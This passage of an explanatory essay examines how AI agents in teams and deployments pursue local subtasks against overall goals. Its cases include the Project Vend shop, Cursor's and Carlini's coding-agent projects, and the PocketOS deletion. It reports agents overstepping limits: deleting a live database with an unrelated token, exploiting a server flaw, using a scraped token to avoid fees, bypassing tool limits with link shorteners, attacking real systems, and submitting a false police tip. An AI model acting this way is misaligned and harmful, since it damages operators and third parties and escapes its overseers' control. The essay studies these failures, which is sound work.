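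To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. The result is observational, and the model reading the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgment. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

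The researchers then tried a range of remedies on the sepsis task.

| Remedy | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Reviews of each module, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close it |
| Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system's safety | Did not close it |
| Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close it |
| A group chat | Narrowed it with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
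| A written safety specification from the manager | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
| One coder as safety lead | Worked well with three of the five models |
| A safety lead and a written specification together | Reliably restored the single agent's level of safety |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file in it, so one agent had a subtask whose local criterion was the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that they were responsible did not have the same effect, perhaps because each could still expect another to act. The written specification seems to have made agents more cautious in writing their own modules, but it did not make them more likely to test the program or notice harm.

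On the news task, the combination brought teams to within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical requests. Teams running Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but with an independent ethics lead added, they wrote more ethical proposals than the single agent. The gaps were mostly smaller for the other models.

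These experiments use the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard. A team that treats fewer patients also spends less, and the instructions did not specify which goal had priority. But the records suggest that many teams did not choose their balance deliberately, since they tested the complete program less often and had fewer chances to see what it would do.

### A million steps without an error

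*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive success of dividing a task among language models. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, leading reasoning models working alone rarely managed more than five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model.

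A separate agent chose each move. It received the strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which went to the next agent.

A small error rate would ruin such a long chain, so several agents answered each step independently until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the correct one wins by a lead of k votes with probability

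1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

For p = 0.999, this gives the following results:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but some positions confused the model repeatedly, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model was confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter answers.

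Voting corrects mistakes in following an instruction but not flaws in the instruction itself. In the Tower of Hanoi with two disks, for example, the best solution moves the small disk to the middle peg, the large disk to the third peg and then the small disk on top of it. Agents instructed to get a disk onto the third peg as soon as possible would vote to move the small one there first. They would then have to move it out of the way, which would bring the solution to four moves instead of three.

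Locally correct moves added up to a correct solution because the strategy specified one move at every position, and that move was on the shortest route to the end. The agents therefore never had to weigh an immediate gain against a continuation value. All they needed to know about the past was the position of the disks and the previous move. Each step depended only on the one before, which made every link in the chain a "bridge" in Yuan and colleagues' terms.

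A strictly sequential task can therefore suit many agents if each handover is short and complete. Handovers still use resources, though. Meyerson and colleagues were able to generate at least three answers for each of more than a million moves, whereas Kim and colleagues' teams had to fit their messages into a fixed budget. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy in advance, and left extending the method to finding strategies for future work. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had agents propose ways to divide the problem and vote on them. The results were promising, but multiplication has known rules for combining the parts, and many practical tasks have no such rules.

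## Documented cases in deployed and tested AI agents

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the local criterion. In deployment, an operator usually states an overall objective, but nobody records how the agent ranked its options at each step, so we have to infer this from its actions. Most of the detailed accounts come from people who built the agents, sold them or were harmed by their mistakes.

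### A shop that pleased its customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and exchanged messages with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. The agent's instructions, quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products and to avoid going bankrupt.

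The agent's overall objective was to make a profit from the shop. Each conversation with a customer was a subtask, and the agent seems to have judged it by whether the customer left happy. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and let many others use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop failed to make money, and its value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

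A single discount costs a shop little, but the cost grows when other customers ask for the same one. The agent offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers. At that discount, a product makes a profit only if its list price is more than a third above cost. The agent called this an excellent point and later announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it had to rely on notes.

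Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. That would explain the discounts, but not all of the losses. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Ordering the drinks would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85. For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

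A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a later phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. When a customer asked for a new product, its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering. Prices tended to rise and waits got longer, but weekly losses largely disappeared. The new procedure made the agent consider the cost of a sale while still talking to the customer.

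Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the first from giving so much away.

| Concession to customers | Change after the chief executive arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Free items | Fell by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Refunds and store credits can cost more than discounts because the shop gives up all the revenue from a sale. The chief executive refused over a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money despite the chief executive. A third agent, which made custom clothing and other merchandise, was more successful, partly because its job was clearly separate.

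These figures cannot show how much each change helped, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and customers also grew tired of asking for discounts. But Anthropic counted the forced checks among its most effective changes.

The agents sometimes made poor plans because they lacked a relevant fact. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the chief executive cancelled the plan.

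### Coding agents that avoided hard tasks

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin explained in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the agents at first had equal status and used a shared file to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some agents kept it locked for too long or failed to unlock it, and twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three.

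Lin then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. None took responsibility for making a feature work from end to end, and the project went long periods without progress. Lin does not say how much time or money this took.

The overall objective was a working browser, and each agent claimed its own subtask. Its local criterion seems to have been to finish something without getting in another agent's way. For example, if small repairs succeed 95% of the time and a rewrite of the page-layout code succeeds half the time, an agent that ranks tasks by their chance of success will choose a repair, and so will the other nineteen, even though no page will display properly until someone does the rewrite. The agents could have seen from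 the shared file that nobody was doing the rewrite, but that would not have given any of them a reason to take it on.

Cursor tried several ways of dividing the work, which Lin described at greater length in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

| Division of work | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal agents that choose their own tasks | Nobody took on the hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor that directs workers, and a judge that decides whether to continue | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan was hard to change |
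| One executor that plans, directs, reviews and merges the work | It paused at random, did the work itself and declared success too early |
| Planners that write no code, and workers that only carry out tasks | Cursor kept this arrangement |

In the final arrangement, one planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and can give parts of it to subplanners. Workers have no information about the larger system and do not communicate with one another. They can focus on their own tasks because a planner has already decided that those tasks are worth doing. When a worker finishes, it reports what it did, its concerns, and any departures from the plan, which helps the planner choose the next tasks. The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

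For a time, Cursor also required the code to be completely correct before every commit, and found that this could slow down the whole project. A single typo could stop all the work, and many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin decided to accept a small, steady number of errors and suggested having an agent clean up a copy of the code before each release. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged all the other agents' work, because hundreds of them had to wait for it.

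Lin blamed other problems on the instructions. Agents told to implement the web's technical specifications spent their time on features that people rarely use. They also neglected speed until Cursor gave them explicit requirements and time limits.

The first version of the browser did not support JavaScript, and its design turned out to be unsuitable for a full browser. Lin called this a failure of the initial specification. If the agents knew that a full browser would come next, they also completed the subtask in a way that left the project in a poor state for later work; otherwise, they built what Cursor had asked for.

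### Sixteen agents and one bug

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. It had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini wrote in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) that he did not use an orchestrator and that each agent claimed a task by writing a small file that named it.

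Splitting the work among 16 agents worked while there were many separate tests to pass. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on compiling a different small program. But compiling the kernel was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents did not help.

Fixing the bug made sense for each agent, but fifteen of the sixteen fixes were redundant. Knowing what the others were doing would not have helped much, because the agents could not find the next bug until the first was fixed. Carlini had to divide the work differently. He compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in the files compiled with the new compiler, and an agent could narrow the search by compiling more of them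 with GCC. This let different agents look for different bugs.

Some pairs of files worked when the new compiler compiled only one of them and a different compiler compiled the other, but failed when the new compiler compiled both. Its output for each file therefore couldn't be judged separately, and finding these pairs took a further technique.

Near the end of the compiler project, agents often broke existing features when adding new ones. An agent focused on its own feature could easily miss damage elsewhere. Carlini set up automatic tests to keep new commits from breaking existing code. He also reported that new features and fixes frequently broke things when he tried to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, so the tests may not have solved the problem completely. He assigned some agents tasks that covered the whole program, such as merging duplicate code and criticising the design.

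The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, but Carlini does not estimate how much of that was wasted on duplicated work. The compiler can build Linux for three families of processors, though for one it relies on GCC for an early stage of booting. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who called the compiler a competent textbook implementation and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

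Strict checks seem to have helped Carlini but not Cursor, possibly because Carlini only tried to protect what already worked, while Cursor required everything to be correct. The pace of work may also have mattered. If one change in a hundred contained an error, 1,000 changes an hour would produce ten errors an hour, and a rule that stopped everyone after each error would leave little time for work. Carlini's agents completed about six sessions an hour, so at one change per session, an error would appear about every 17 hours. Neither Carlini nor Lin tested this explanation.

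### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's main database in nine seconds. Crane, the company's founder, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing routine work in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of a system used for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume contained the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place, so the agent deleted those too. The most recent remaining backup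 was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to pick up cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*.

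Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He argued that Cursor's advertised safeguards had failed, and that Railway's faults were arguably worse because it did not ask for confirmation, gave every token full powers and kept backups with the original data. He quoted Railway's chief executive as replying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his post, which includes little of either company's side. But the weaknesses he described at Railway would have made a mistaken deletion damaging whether a person or an agent made it.

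When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken a rule against unrequested destructive actions. The Verge advised caution about such details because some came from the chatbot itself.

The overall objective was to keep PocketOS's service running, and the subtask was to clear the credential fault so that work could continue. If the agent's explanation is accurate, it did not know that the volume held live data. It should still have asked before deleting it. Suppose asking would take 15 minutes and deleting live data would create 1,000 hours of work. Deleting without asking would make sense only if the chance that the volume held live data were below 1 in 4,000. A confirmation message naming the live database would have given the agent the missing information, and a token limited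 to web addresses would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed.

### Working around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unwanted actions by Claude models on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives more detail from the same report.

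In one case, Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and exploited it to run commands on the server. In another case, while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee.

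Anthropic described most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. The overall objective was to complete the research by acceptable means. The subtask was to obtain a tool or some data, and the model seems to have chosen actions based on whether they would achieve this. A less capable model might have done less harm because it would not have found a way in.

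Anthropic said the cases had minimal effect in the real world, but it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. The harm to Anthropic from losing that access probably far outweighed the data's value to either project.

Telling a model that a restriction is deliberate or that breaking it could do real harm may not be enough to stop it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later edited a transcript to include stronger signs that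 the systems were real. It reported that Claude Mythos 5 then recognised that it was more likely to do real harm but attacked anyway. This suggests that missing information was not the only cause of the attacks, at least in a test where the model's task was to attack.

The false homicide tip had a different cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting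 it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that the model was apparently just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

### Conflicts, bad instructions and errors

The table sorts these failures into three of the types introduced at the start: a conflict between part and whole, a badly specified objective, and plain error.

| Failure | Most likely type | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
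|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts and gifts in the shop | Conflict | Fairly high | Pleasing people may have been a separate goal |
| The ignored Irn-Bru offer and made-up account | Plain error | High | Anthropic describes them only briefly |
| Coding agents avoiding hard tasks | Conflict | Moderate | The agents' criterion is an inference |
| The rule that all code must be correct | Conflict | High | Cursor published no measurements |
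| Work on obscure browser features | Badly specified objective | High | The full instructions are not public |
| Sixteen agents fixing one bug | Conflict | Moderate | They may have had nothing more useful to do |
| New compiler features breaking old ones | Conflict | Fairly high | Some were probably ordinary coding mistakes |
| The PocketOS deletion | Conflict and plain error | Low | The agent's reasons are uncertain |
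| Working around restrictions | Conflict | Moderate | The models' full instructions are not public |
| The false police tip | Badly specified objective | Fairly high | A sensible agent might have stopped without a rule |

It is unclear whether the shop's agent would still have disagreed with its operators if it had seen every consequence of its discounts. It accepted the employee's criticism and planned to end the codes, which suggests that it shared the goal of making a profit. But it returned to offering discounts within days, and it may have either forgotten the plan or cared more about pleasing the next customer.

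Whether the PocketOS case was a conflict between subtask and overall objective depends on what the agent was trying to do. If it was trying only to clear the fault, regardless of what the volume contained, the case was a conflict, because doing this more skilfully would not have saved the database. If it was trying to protect live data but mistook the volume for a test copy, a more careful check would have prevented the loss. The agent's own explanation supports the second reading, but its failure to check something so important suggests that it gave too little weight to the rest of the business.

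### How often such failures happen

Published incidents cannot show how common these failures are. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of unauthorised access, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth case among transcripts it had missed, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar or greater severity, so the four cases amount to about one in 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included so many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible. Neither rate would apply to a company that uses agents to manage its databases.

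The record also depends on what companies notice and choose to publish. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the police tip, although the model had submitted it during one of the company's own tests. A business that loses data may choose not to disclose it, and few people write about an agent that met a restriction and stopped. The accounts of the shop and the coding projects are more useful here because they cover weeks or months of work and include successes as well as failures. Some failures recurred within a project, but there are too few such projects to estimate a general rate.
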